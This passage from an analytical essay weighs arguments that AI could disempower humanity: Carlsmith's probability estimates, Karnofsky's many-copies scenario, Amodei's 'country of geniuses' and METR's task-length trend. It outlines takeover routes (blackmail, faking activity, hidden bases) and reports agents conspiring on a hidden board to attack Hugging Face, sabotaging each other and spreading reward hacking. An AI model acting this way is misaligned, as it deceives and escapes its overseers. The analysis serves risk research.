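| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
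| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The first number comes from his forecast of AI progress, which draws on work by Cotra and others at Open Philanthropy. The second reflects how useful planning and awareness are in most jobs. He left a 20% chance that the world would instead rely on collections of specialized systems that don't function as a planner even when combined. Companies now compete to sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so that outcome looks less likely than it did in 2021.

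Premise 3 concerns only the circumstances a system will actually meet. Carlsmith thinks it would be very difficult to build a capable system that would never seek power, whatever the circumstances. But developers only need one that behaves in the circumstances it will meet, and they can limit its abilities, monitor it, and train hard against any power-seeking they observe. He therefore thought it more likely than not that safe systems would not be much harder to build. Developers could still fail if the system understands that it is being tested. If deployment would serve its goals, it has good reason to behave well until it is deployed.

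The trillion dollars in premise 4 is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expected smaller failures to come first and alarm people, and companies have obvious reasons to avoid trillion-dollar losses. But he was pessimistic about international coordination. Some developers will be more reckless than others, and the cautious ones will feel pressure to keep up.

Ben Garfinkel, who commented on earlier drafts, had argued for optimism about this step. If progress is gradual, he said, people should notice a serious problem well before it becomes catastrophic, and they presumably won't go on building systems that keep failing in the same frightening way. Carlsmith replied that noticing a problem doesn't solve it. A developer who punishes an AI for lying may only teach it to lie undetected. More capable systems will also be better at predicting when they would be caught, so the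 warnings could become rarer while the problem remained. And some people will go ahead even if the warnings are clear. Climate change has continued to get worse even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to reach a consensus by the 1980s.

Premise 5 is the very large step from a very expensive disaster to the end of human control. Carlsmith thought people were somewhat more likely than not to stop the process in time. At premise 6, he gave a 5% chance that a future run by AI systems we had lost control of would turn out well anyway.

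In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Greater confidence about technical progress can't easily explain the change. If we treat the first two premises in the table as certain and leave the others alone, the product is still only 9.9%. He had said he would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit the premises, which would bring the total just above 10%. Unless that addition accounts for the increase, he must have become more pessimistic about whether people can build safe systems, avoid deploying unsafe ones, or regain control afterwards.

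### Which abilities give power

By definition, a decisive strategic advantage is enough to win, and nobody can stop prepotent AI. Saying that an AI with that much power would be dangerous is like saying that a lethal dose of a drug would kill you. It is more useful to know how capable an AI must be to have that power, just as it is more useful to know how much of the drug is lethal.

Carlsmith comes closer than the others to providing a standard, because he names tasks. But he admits that his standard is imprecise and may include systems that pose no great threat, even in large numbers. He knows of no threshold of ability that is both necessary and sufficient for the danger, and he doubts that one exists. An AI that hacks better than any human would not necessarily gain control of the world, because that also depends on how good computer security is by then and whether the defenders have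 AI of their own.

How skilled an AI must be to pose a danger with biological weapons depends on how well the world can defend itself against disease. The LessWrong copy of *Some conceptual highlights*, Sotala's summary, gives this example and adds that human-level intelligence is already enough to do enormous damage. Whoever has authority over a nuclear arsenal could start a third world war without any superhuman abilities. That power comes from a position rather than from talent, and people could give an AI such a position.

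Carlsmith lists ways an AI might gain power, along with many obstacles. It might steal money or computing power, run many copies of itself, hire or blackmail people, take over automated factories, influence politics, or invent new weapons. But chip factories cost billions of dollars, laboratories take time and are hard to hide, and an AI that outperforms the best individual worker won't necessarily outperform a well-equipped organization. The list suggests, as Carlsmith intended, that an AI seeking power would have difficulty getting and keeping it.

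Critch and Krueger think a system might need only one of these abilities, if it is extreme enough. Readers discussing Bostrom's list of "superpowers" in the comments on *Superintelligence 8* suggested that an AI could use one of them to acquire others. An AI that was superb at manipulation could get human researchers to improve it, and one that was superb at hacking could steal money to pay for whatever it couldn't do itself. One reader worried about an AI that excelled only at finance or war and worked inside a respectable hedge fund or army, where it might be impossible to stop before it was too late.

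However, these chains can fail at any step the AI handles badly. An AI that is brilliant at hacking but has a poor sense of what people notice will be caught after its first big theft. To turn one superhuman ability into general power, an AI would need to be at least competent at the steps in between, or have other systems or human helpers to cover its weaknesses. That requires far less than superintelligence, but more than one exceptional ability. If AI stays as uneven as Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect, its weaknesses may protect us for a while, though nobody can say for how long without knowing what they are. The argument therefore depends partly on whether abilities tend to improve together, which a later section discusses, and on whether people can limit an AI's power even as its capabilities grow, as Narayanan and Kapoor claim.

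Some of the people most worried about AI still treat the level of intelligence at which it becomes deadly as unknown. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) set out about 400 research questions for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants the world to be able to halt advanced AI development. In one of their scenarios, the United States races to build AI that would give it a decisive strategic advantage. They think this would be a terrible idea, partly because the AI might seize power for itself. They list the "intelligence level" needed for such an advantage as an open question.

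If a narrower ability were enough for a decisive strategic advantage, a government seeking one could stop at a weaker and less dangerous AI. Barnett and Scher mention several candidates, including destroying rivals' nuclear and AI arsenals, persuading so effectively that no attack is necessary, and gaining wealth from AI that can replace human workers. They assume only that achieving the advantage is neither trivially easy nor impossible, which leaves a very wide range of possible difficulty.

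Their phrase "intelligence level" also brings back the single scale that the idea of strategic advantage was supposed to avoid. It would be better to ask which abilities are needed, and how far they must exceed what the other side can defend against. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* begins a series that takes this approach, estimating how plausible each possible route to world domination is. Pimpale notes that much of AI policy already assumes some such route exists.

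### Reviewers and the problem with multiplying

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities. Nate Soares put the chance of catastrophe above three in four, while the philosopher David Thorstad put it below one in a million. When careful readers of the same argument differ by a factor of nearly a million, it's hard to treat any one product of such probabilities as a measurement. Carlsmith's own low and high guesses gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

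Soares thought that the format lowered the final probability, a tendency that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted in their own method. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone who never gives any premise more than 90% can't get a combined probability above 53% from six premises, or 35% from ten, however strong the evidence.

Multiplying the probabilities also understates the risk if the forecaster ignores causes that the steps share. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of three steps toward disaster has an 80% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each step then has an average chance of 45%, and multiplying the three averages gives about 9%. But all three steps happen 51% of the time in the hard case and almost never in the easy case, so the true risk is about 26%. A forecaster can avoid the mistake by estimating each step's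 probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened, which here raises the second to 72% and the third to 79%. Carlsmith tried to do this, and said that premise 4 became much more likely once he assumed premises 2 and 3.

Carlsmith also checked his estimate by rewriting the argument with three premises instead of six. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and the result was again about 5%. This is a weak test, because he was deliberately trying to keep his numbers consistent and had grown used to the longer version. The six premises also leave out some disasters, such as those that could follow if scientists built a dangerous system out of curiosity or someone released one by accident. He therefore described estimates based on his premises as lower bounds for the risk from power-seeking AI.

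Other considerations suggest that the estimate may be too high. He felt that his story was "a very specific way things could go", and that predictions of this type usually turn out wrong. Most of the people he discussed it with were friends and colleagues who already worried about AI. These problems could make the individual probabilities too high, and therefore their product too. Using fewer premises would fix neither problem, because neither comes from multiplication.

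Thorstad has since argued on his blog *Reflective Altruism* that they are much too high. He concentrates on the step from having goals to seeking power. Most people would find a billion dollars useful, but few plan to rob a bank. Similarly, more power may well help an AI achieve almost anything, but it doesn't follow that the AI would pursue power, let alone to the point of disempowering humanity. Thorstad finds little argument in the report for that stronger claim.

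Carlsmith's structure gives him a partial reply. He puts damaging attempts to gain power in premise 4 and total disempowerment in premise 5, which cuts the remaining probability by more than half. He also allows that training might remove an AI's willingness to harm people while leaving it inclined to seek power in milder ways. But a separate premise only makes room for doubt, and Thorstad wants a reason to think that the probability of premise 5 is as high as 40%. Soares would answer that an AI with objectives even slightly different from ours has no reason to stop where we would. Their enormous disagreement is mostly about whether such an AI would stop, and defining the danger by power doesn't help settle that.

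### Loss of control without a takeover

A different objection is that these arguments concern the wrong kind of event. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could end humanity's prospects. *Decisive* risk comes from abrupt, large-scale events, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. *Accumulative* risk comes from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until something sets off a collapse from which it can't recover. She thinks writers on existential risk have concentrated on the first and dismissed the second as ordinary social problems.

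In her example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalized propaganda have made it almost impossible to agree on facts. Governments watch everyone, and criminals can break into household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off the electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments that no longer trust each other or their citizens can't organize a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. None of the AI systems involved was power-seeking, and none had to outperform humans at a long list of tasks.

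Kasirzadeh groups Carlsmith with the decisive view because the catastrophe he describes comes from extremely powerful AI, even if that AI isn't general. The grouping is only partly fair, because Carlsmith allows the damage to build up over years and across many competing systems. Critch and Krueger likewise include an AI that persuades nations to surrender control gradually. But Carlsmith does leave out Kasirzadeh's scenario, because his argument covers only AI that seeks power.

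He made the restriction because he reasoned that an AI that doesn't seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and won't resist when people try to stop it. People should therefore be able to notice the problem and correct it before it threatens everyone. Kasirzadeh's scenario casts doubt on this assumption, because if AI has already damaged the press, the courts, the economy and trust between countries, there may be no one left who can correct the problem.

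Critch and Krueger noticed a similar gap. Their second condition says that people couldn't stop the change even if they all agreed to. They also mention a category of AI that would lead to human extinction even though people could have prevented it at every point but never did. They say this category might be very important, but set it aside. It could easily be the more realistic danger, because all of humanity seldom agrees on anything.

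*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) offers some support for Kasirzadeh's position. It argues that existing AI can make other disasters more likely, although it can't cause one by itself. An AI arms race, for instance, could raise the chance of war between great powers and make it harder for them to cooperate on anything else. AI doesn't need a particular level of ability to do this, but it does need to have a large enough effect on how states, companies and citizens treat each other.

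The weak point in the accumulative argument is the claim that society could never recover. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that many civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a local crisis can quickly become global, but much weaker evidence that a global crisis can become permanent, since the world economy recovered within a few years. She calls for computer simulations of how these disruptions interact, and without those or something similar, it's difficult to say how large the risk is.

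The scalar critique applies less to Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk than to Bostrom's or Carlsmith's arguments, because accumulative risk doesn't require any AI to defeat anyone. Kasirzadeh's catastrophe may also leave nobody with the power that humans used to have, whereas in Carlsmith's that power ends up with AI systems.

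## Many human-level copies working together

Carlsmith's power-seeking systems still have to beat the best humans at something important. Holden Karnofsky dropped that requirement in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog, Cold Takes. He supposed that AI might never be much more capable than people and argued that it could overpower them anyway, because there could be so many AIs. He reasoned that we would worry if a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet were trying to bring down civilization over the internet, and that AIs without bodies would be in much the same position.

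In the essay, Karnofsky asks only whether AIs could defeat humanity if they tried. He defines defeat as killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everybody. He sets aside why AIs would want to do this, and asks the reader to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that team up against humanity.

### How many copies

Developing an AI takes far more computation than running it, much as Windows cost Microsoft far more to write than it costs a customer to use. A company that has just trained a human-level AI therefore owns enough computers to run a great many copies. If training took C operations and one copy needs r operations a second, the same amount of computation will run

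N = C / (r × 3.15 × 10⁷)

copies for a year, because a year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds. Karnofsky took C to be 10³⁰ and r to be 10¹⁴. That gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, or about 320 million copies working for a year. If the training run had taken only four months, the same machines could run three times as many copies at once.

Karnofsky wrote that this population would be over a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel, over a hundred times the size of the US armed forces including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each, which might soon bring their number into the billions. If each had the skills of a scientist, a software engineer or a financial trader, their "virtual economy" could grow as large as the human one.

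Both of his inputs come from the 2020 report that set out Ajeya Cotra's brain-based estimates, but neither is her central estimate. His figure for the compute needed to run each copy is about a tenth of hers. His figure for training compute is about ten times what she expected to be available in 2036, and falls around the 30th percentile of what she thought necessary if the system could learn from short tasks. He chose these figures to describe a world where such AI arrives early, and said that her central assumptions would give even more copies. That is true only because her assumptions include a much larger training run. Combining her figure for running each copy with his figure for training would cut the number of copies to 32 million.

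Training on this scale is a long way off, and developers have built the models of late 2026 with far less computation. At 2021 prices, 10³⁰ operations would have cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of what the world produced that year. A million chips each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need more than 30 years.

The ratio between the computation needed to train a model and to run it has also changed, which matters more to the argument. A common rule of thumb for language models is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), and running the model takes two. The number of parameters cancels out, so the computation used in training can run the model for about three times as many tokens as it trained on. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens could therefore produce 60 trillion more with the same computation. At ten tokens a second, which is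 faster than anyone talks, that is enough for about 190,000 copies to work for a year, roughly the staff of Google rather than a thousand times as many.

Some newer trends raise that number. Developers now train models on huge numbers of practice problems, which adds to the computation used in training but not to the computation needed to run the finished model. Companies have also built many more computers than training requires, so that they can serve customers. On the other hand, models now do much of their work by reasoning at length, so each copy uses more tokens per task. The formula is sound, but the estimate of hundreds of millions depends on guesses about hardware and training methods, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction.

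### Amodei's country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, popularized a similar picture in 2024 when he described powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He used the phrase again in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) to explain the danger. He expects that the computers used to train such a model could run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. By his estimate, this matches the size of the clusters that companies plan for around 2027. Five million copies at ten times human speed would do the work of 50 million people, the population he gives his imaginary country.

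Amodei asks the reader to imagine being national security adviser to a major state on the day this country appears. The adviser would have to worry about what the country wants, whether terrorists could hire its citizens, whether a dictator might own it, and whether it would put everyone else out of work or change the world too fast. Amodei thinks the country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. He rejects the claim that AI will inevitably make that choice, but he considers the risk real.

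Unlike Karnofsky, Amodei doesn't grant the critics that AI may stay near the human level. He defines each citizen of this country as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and more skilled than the most capable people at anything they could do through a computer. That is very close to Bostrom's superintelligence, and later in the essay he writes of a "superintelligent genius" in everyone's pocket. Much of his argument's force comes from how capable the geniuses are, even though it sounds like an argument about population. Nobody expects South Korea to take over the world, though it has about 50 million people, many of them brilliant.

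### What "human-level" means for an uneven system

Karnofsky's human-level AI can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do. Real systems acquire abilities unevenly, so by the time one reached the human level at its worst task, it would probably be far better than people at its best ones. Such a system would dominate a typical remote worker, in the sense defined earlier. AI that is merely human-level at everything may never exist. This makes Karnofsky's scenario more dangerous than his argument requires, but it also means that the argument soon involves superhuman ability.

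If the system still has gaps, copying it won't fill them, because copying only multiplies the abilities it already has. Among 300 million people there will be surgeons, negotiators, burglars and thousands of others who can do what the rest cannot. But if an AI can't tell when people are becoming suspicious, none of its 300 million copies can either. The copies would have to hire people to do that part of the work or trick them into it, and those people could refuse or give the AIs away. Similarly, a thousand copies that can each do an hour's work may not be able to complete a project that would take one worker a thousand hours.

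### Whether copies add up

The clearest example of what isolated copies can do comes from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI published the results of giving an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems from most areas of the subject. The model made progress on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that it fully solved 63% of these and solved special cases of another 27%. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which the paper values very roughly at $100 to $1,000. That is too little computing to run one of the 10,000-agent swarms that OpenAI had used before. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent.

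No mathematician could have worked on so many subjects, and the copies did it without working together. So having many copies helps a great deal when a job divides into separate pieces. But the model made no progress on more than 90% of the problems, and whether additional copies would help with those depends on why it failed. If every attempt at every problem had an independent 10% chance of success, 20 copies would solve about 88% of the problems (1 − 0.9²⁰). If the model could always solve one problem in ten and never the others, 20 copies would still solve only 10%. We can't tell these cases apart from a single attempt at each problem. The truth presumably lies somewhere between them, and the closer it is to the second case, the less additional copies would help.

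Experiments suggest that copies do behave alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 30 agents set out to build a game and 18 gave their separate versions of the code the same name. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to make something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could talk to each other. In another test, agents sharing a computer system all tried to get ahead in the queue by sending requests as fast as possible. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, since they will have different information and come from different companies, but still less than people do.

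Teamwork can help AI agents. Anthropic had 45 agents with a shared forum look for security flaws in 15 software projects, and compared them with agents that each searched an assigned section alone. The team found 266 flaws and the solitary agents 21, but this gap overstates the benefit of teamwork because the team also used four times as many tokens and could search anywhere. In the core code, where both groups looked, they found about the same number of flaws per token. The team also missed nine of the 21 flaws that the solitary agents found.

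Building something together is harder than searching in parallel. When Anthropic asked groups of up to 80 agents to write a fantasy game, the groups produced bad games whether or not one agent served as chief executive. Some older models wrote hundreds of pieces of code that conflicted and never became part of the game. Two newer models avoided conflicts mostly by keeping to their own files, though the most recent model, Sonnet 5, shared files and still got its work accepted.

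### Whether copies coordinate

A large and capable population of AIs would be a collective threat only if its members acted together. Critics of Karnofsky's essay asked why AIs from different companies would share a goal, or trust each other enough to plot. Anything that helped one AI check another's intentions would also help the people overseeing them, who could pose as fellow conspirators and ask about the plan. Companies would also have their own AIs watching for trouble.

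Karnofsky replied that nobody should take such powerful methods of oversight for granted. He added that he would feel extremely nervous if every AI wanted to defeat humanity and safety depended on their failing to cooperate because they wanted different things afterwards. In his essay, he gives a similar answer to the hope that many companies with many AIs will keep each other in check, since what matters is the total strength of the AIs against that of the humans. Amodei also doubts that balance because companies train their AIs by similar methods, and perhaps from only a few underlying models, so the systems meant to restrain each other may fail in the same way at the same time.

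In July 2026, a large number of AI agents conspired. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work separately on a very hard cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them met on a hidden message board, where they traded over 70,000 messages and files and set up a hierarchy with its own management rules. Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

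The critics had expected trust between AIs to be difficult, but these agents established it within days. However, they all worked for one company, and their shared goal was to beat the test. William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation adds in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) that OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring for these tests, and that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. He still concludes that AIs may not need a secret, lasting goal to turn on people together, because the same situation can lead many copies to misbehave at once. He also expects large-scale plots to attract the more ambitious agents, since they need help most, though he calls the evidence for this mixed.

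Copies of one model do not always cooperate. Anthropic asked three copies to convert the same program into three different programming languages, without telling them about each other. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote software to destroy each other's work. Most runs with two of the older models ended by force or never settled, while Mythos 5, one of the newest, reached a truce in 98% of its runs. Coordination seems to depend on what the copies are trying to do and how well they understand each other's aims, and newer models are getting better at it.

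Bad behavior can also spread among agents without any plan. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Sumer Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions forbade tricks to pass a test. They could act honestly, by submitting correct code and failing or by reporting the faulty test, or they could cheat by writing code that gave the required wrong answer.

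Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Of the agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly prevented this. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then found one in the record still cheated. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem later in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record).

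Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code of six neighbors, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. After three rounds, cheating had reached 30% in networks where planted honest agents stayed silent and 12% where they warned the others. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

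These results show that testing one copy alone can badly mislead us about how a million will behave. They are weaker evidence for a revolt, because copying a neighbor's shortcut is not a strategy for taking power, every task had the same kind of faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Fourteen of the 17 experiments used a single OpenAI model. When Vaid tried Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A mixed population might therefore contain many members that refuse to go along, which counts against Amodei's fear that all the systems will fail together.

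Refusing may not be enough, however. In a Google DeepMind experiment with a swarm of 100 agents, 14% cheated despite instructions not to, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. Tbreak reported that about 24% became whistleblowers who checked the fake proofs, warned the others and filed complaints. They outnumbered the cheats but couldn't stop them because they had no tools for enforcing the rules.

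### Laboratories and off switches

Critics who tried to fill in the details of the 2036 scenario doubted that anyone could put hundreds of millions of new workers to use within a year. A manager who suddenly received a million staff would have to invent jobs for them and a hierarchy to supervise them. Anything physical they designed would still need prototypes, factories, customers and often a regulator's approval, and by then a rival might have human-level AI too. This is a practical version of Kelly's complaint about thinkism, since an AI that thinks a hundred times faster than a chemist must still wait just as long for a reaction to finish.

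The Hugging Face attack weakens the point about management, because more than a thousand agents devised their own hierarchy within days. The point about laboratories holds up better. The need for laboratories limits work on new weapons and medicines, but it limits hacking, fraud, persuasion and finance much less, and a large population of copies could begin work in those areas at once.

The same critics thought Karnofsky had left out geopolitics. They expected the United States and China to compete for chips in the years before 2036, and whichever was behind might be tempted to sabotage the leader. Governments would probably pay for the first human-level AI and put it to military use. They might house it in fortified sites with their own electricity, built to survive a missile strike. The critics still found a takeover plausible, and they doubted that it would need hundreds of millions of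 copies.

Karnofsky had already considered whether people could switch the computers off. He thought the AIs would behave well and let their numbers grow until they had a safe base, which he called an "AI headquarters". They could pay, deceive or blackmail people into renting property and servers for them. They could also fake their activity on a company's own machines so that they seemed to be working for it. Once they had a base, they could build weapons and become as risky to attack as many small countries. He expected some warning signs, but compared the situation to a revolution, in which people who have kept quiet for years start fighting as soon as they think they can win. Governments that built fortified sites for military AI would make much of this effort unnecessary.

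A headquarters for the AIs would be harder to hide than a person, because it would use so much power. On Karnofsky's figures, a chip that does 10¹⁵ operations a second can run ten copies, so a headquarters for about three million copies, 1% of the AI population he starts with, would need some 300,000 chips. If each used a kilowatt, the site would draw 300 megawatts, as much as a large data center, and whoever supplied the power would notice who was paying for it. Better chips would shrink the site. The AIs could also spread across many rented servers, but they would run more slowly and there would be a greater risk that one of them is caught.

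Karnofsky argues that keeping the number of AIs small would not remove the danger. If the world were full of powerful computers that people had chosen not to run AI on, one escaped system could hack or rent them and run many copies of itself. He borrows an image from the researcher Carl Shulman, comparing this situation to dry tinder waiting for a spark. Restricting AI would work only if people also secured the hardware, and Karnofsky had a low opinion of the world's computer security.

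### Whether only the word changed

Karnofsky says his argument works without superintelligence, which he takes to mean capabilities vastly beyond those of humans. Bostrom's book uses the word more broadly, to cover three forms. Only a *quality superintelligence* has to have an individual mind much smarter than a human's. A *speed superintelligence* just works much faster, and a *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance, across many very general fields, far exceeds that of any existing system. Bostrom illustrates the collective form with an imaginary planet that has a million times Earth's population and people no smarter than we are.

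Karnofsky's first 320 million copies would fall well short of a collective superintelligence, because they would add only about 6% to the world's working-age population. But his argument depends on the copies multiplying until they rival humanity in numbers and resources, and the AIs Amodei describes work at 10 to 100 times human speed. A population of billions working at that speed, with a common purpose, would plausibly count as both a speed and a collective superintelligence. To that extent, Karnofsky describes one of Bostrom's dangers under another name.

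Changing the name still helps show that the scalar critique is a stronger objection to the quality form than to the other two. We can compare how much work two populations do in a year without deciding whose members are smarter, as long as we specify the work.

Kevin Kelly can hardly object that such a population is impossible, because the new minds he expects in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* include one that can clone itself and stay united with its clones, and several kinds of hive mind. He also argues that a do-everything mind is only a Swiss Army knife, which does many jobs but none of them especially well. That doesn't rule out the population either, since Amodei's country could train different copies to be especially good at different jobs.

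## The length of tasks AI can complete

Extra copies of an AI don't help much when each step of a job depends on the one before. Someone debugging a complicated program, for example, learns from each fix where to look next. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measures how much of this serial work an AI can do. Its measure, the *time horizon*, is the length of task an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length means the time a human expert needs, so the measure doesn't require a judgment about how intelligent the AI is.

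### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, that a computer could score. The shortest, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password, take a person a few seconds. Working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and writing a program to do it, takes about an hour. Making a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

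METR then hired experts to attempt most of the tasks and timed them. The experts had about five years of experience in their field on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, or an estimate by METR's staff if there is no reliable timing.

AI agents attempt the same tasks. An agent is a language model with added software that lets it run commands and see the results. METR runs each agent several times on each task and records how often it succeeds.

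Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S, to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of human time. Using the logarithm makes the step from one hour to two the same size as the step from two hours to four. In its account of the statistics, METR gives a formula that simplifies to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives exactly one half.

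OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is a convenient example. METR estimated its horizon at 137 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%. Putting the second figure into the formula gives β = ln 4 / ln(137/25), or about 0.82, and the curve then predicts GPT-5's chances at any length:

| Time a human expert needs | GPT-5's predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
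| 1 hour | 66% |
| 137 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

The last row is an extrapolation, because METR had no tasks longer than about 30 hours.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take human experts, not how long an agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR's experts came to each task without knowing the project behind it, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can do whatever an experienced employee does in two hours. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some problems from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A task that takes a newcomer two hours might therefore take an insider between 7 and 24 minutes.

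METR counts a task as long only if people can't easily divide it up. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The hundreds of results that OpenAI published in October 2026 don't add up to one long task either, although some of the problems might have taken a mathematician years.

### A trend that has speeded up

In March 2025, the best model Kwa and colleagues tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of about a second. Across 13 models from those six years, the horizon doubled about every seven months. They calculated that if this trend continued, AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031.

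METR revised its tasks in January 2026, raising the total to 228 and the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. In its announcement, METR reported that the trend since 2019 was unchanged but that growth since 2023 looked faster than before. Older models scored lower on the new tasks and recent ones scored higher.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 paper, 2019–2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
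| January 2026 revision, models since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| January 2026 revision, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra wrote in March that her forecast already felt much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post adds that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Agents had also written web browsers and other large programs that would take a person weeks or months, at least when the instructions were very precise.

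By then METR was running out of hard tasks, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called for much longer ones. In May METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long, and it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and found that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. Going from 16 hours to a working month requires 3.4 doublings, which would take about one year at the new rate and two at the old one.

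METR also tested judgment in the update, and the models did less well. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. However, METR rates the designs from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

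### Kelly's missing measurement

Kevin Kelly said in 2017 that he could find no measure on which AI performance doubled at regular intervals. METR has now produced one for software tasks. Its data begin in 2019, two years after Kelly's remark, and the doublings have since become more frequent.

The result also holds up under considerable uncertainty about the timings. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for failed human attempts and errors in the estimated task lengths. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If METR overestimated every task's length by the same factor, each model's horizon would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time wouldn't change.

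Whether METR's trend also refutes Kelly's broader claim that AI's performance wasn't growing exponentially depends on the units used to measure performance. In METR's formula, an agent's chance of success depends on the logarithm of its horizon. If ability is measured by that logarithm, each doubling of the horizon adds the same amount, so the exponential curve becomes a straight line. This description fits the data equally well and agrees with what Ray Kurzweil told Kelly.

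Multiplying the human time by ten doesn't always make a task harder for a machine by the same amount, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined the records of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Brock raised the same problem about IQ.

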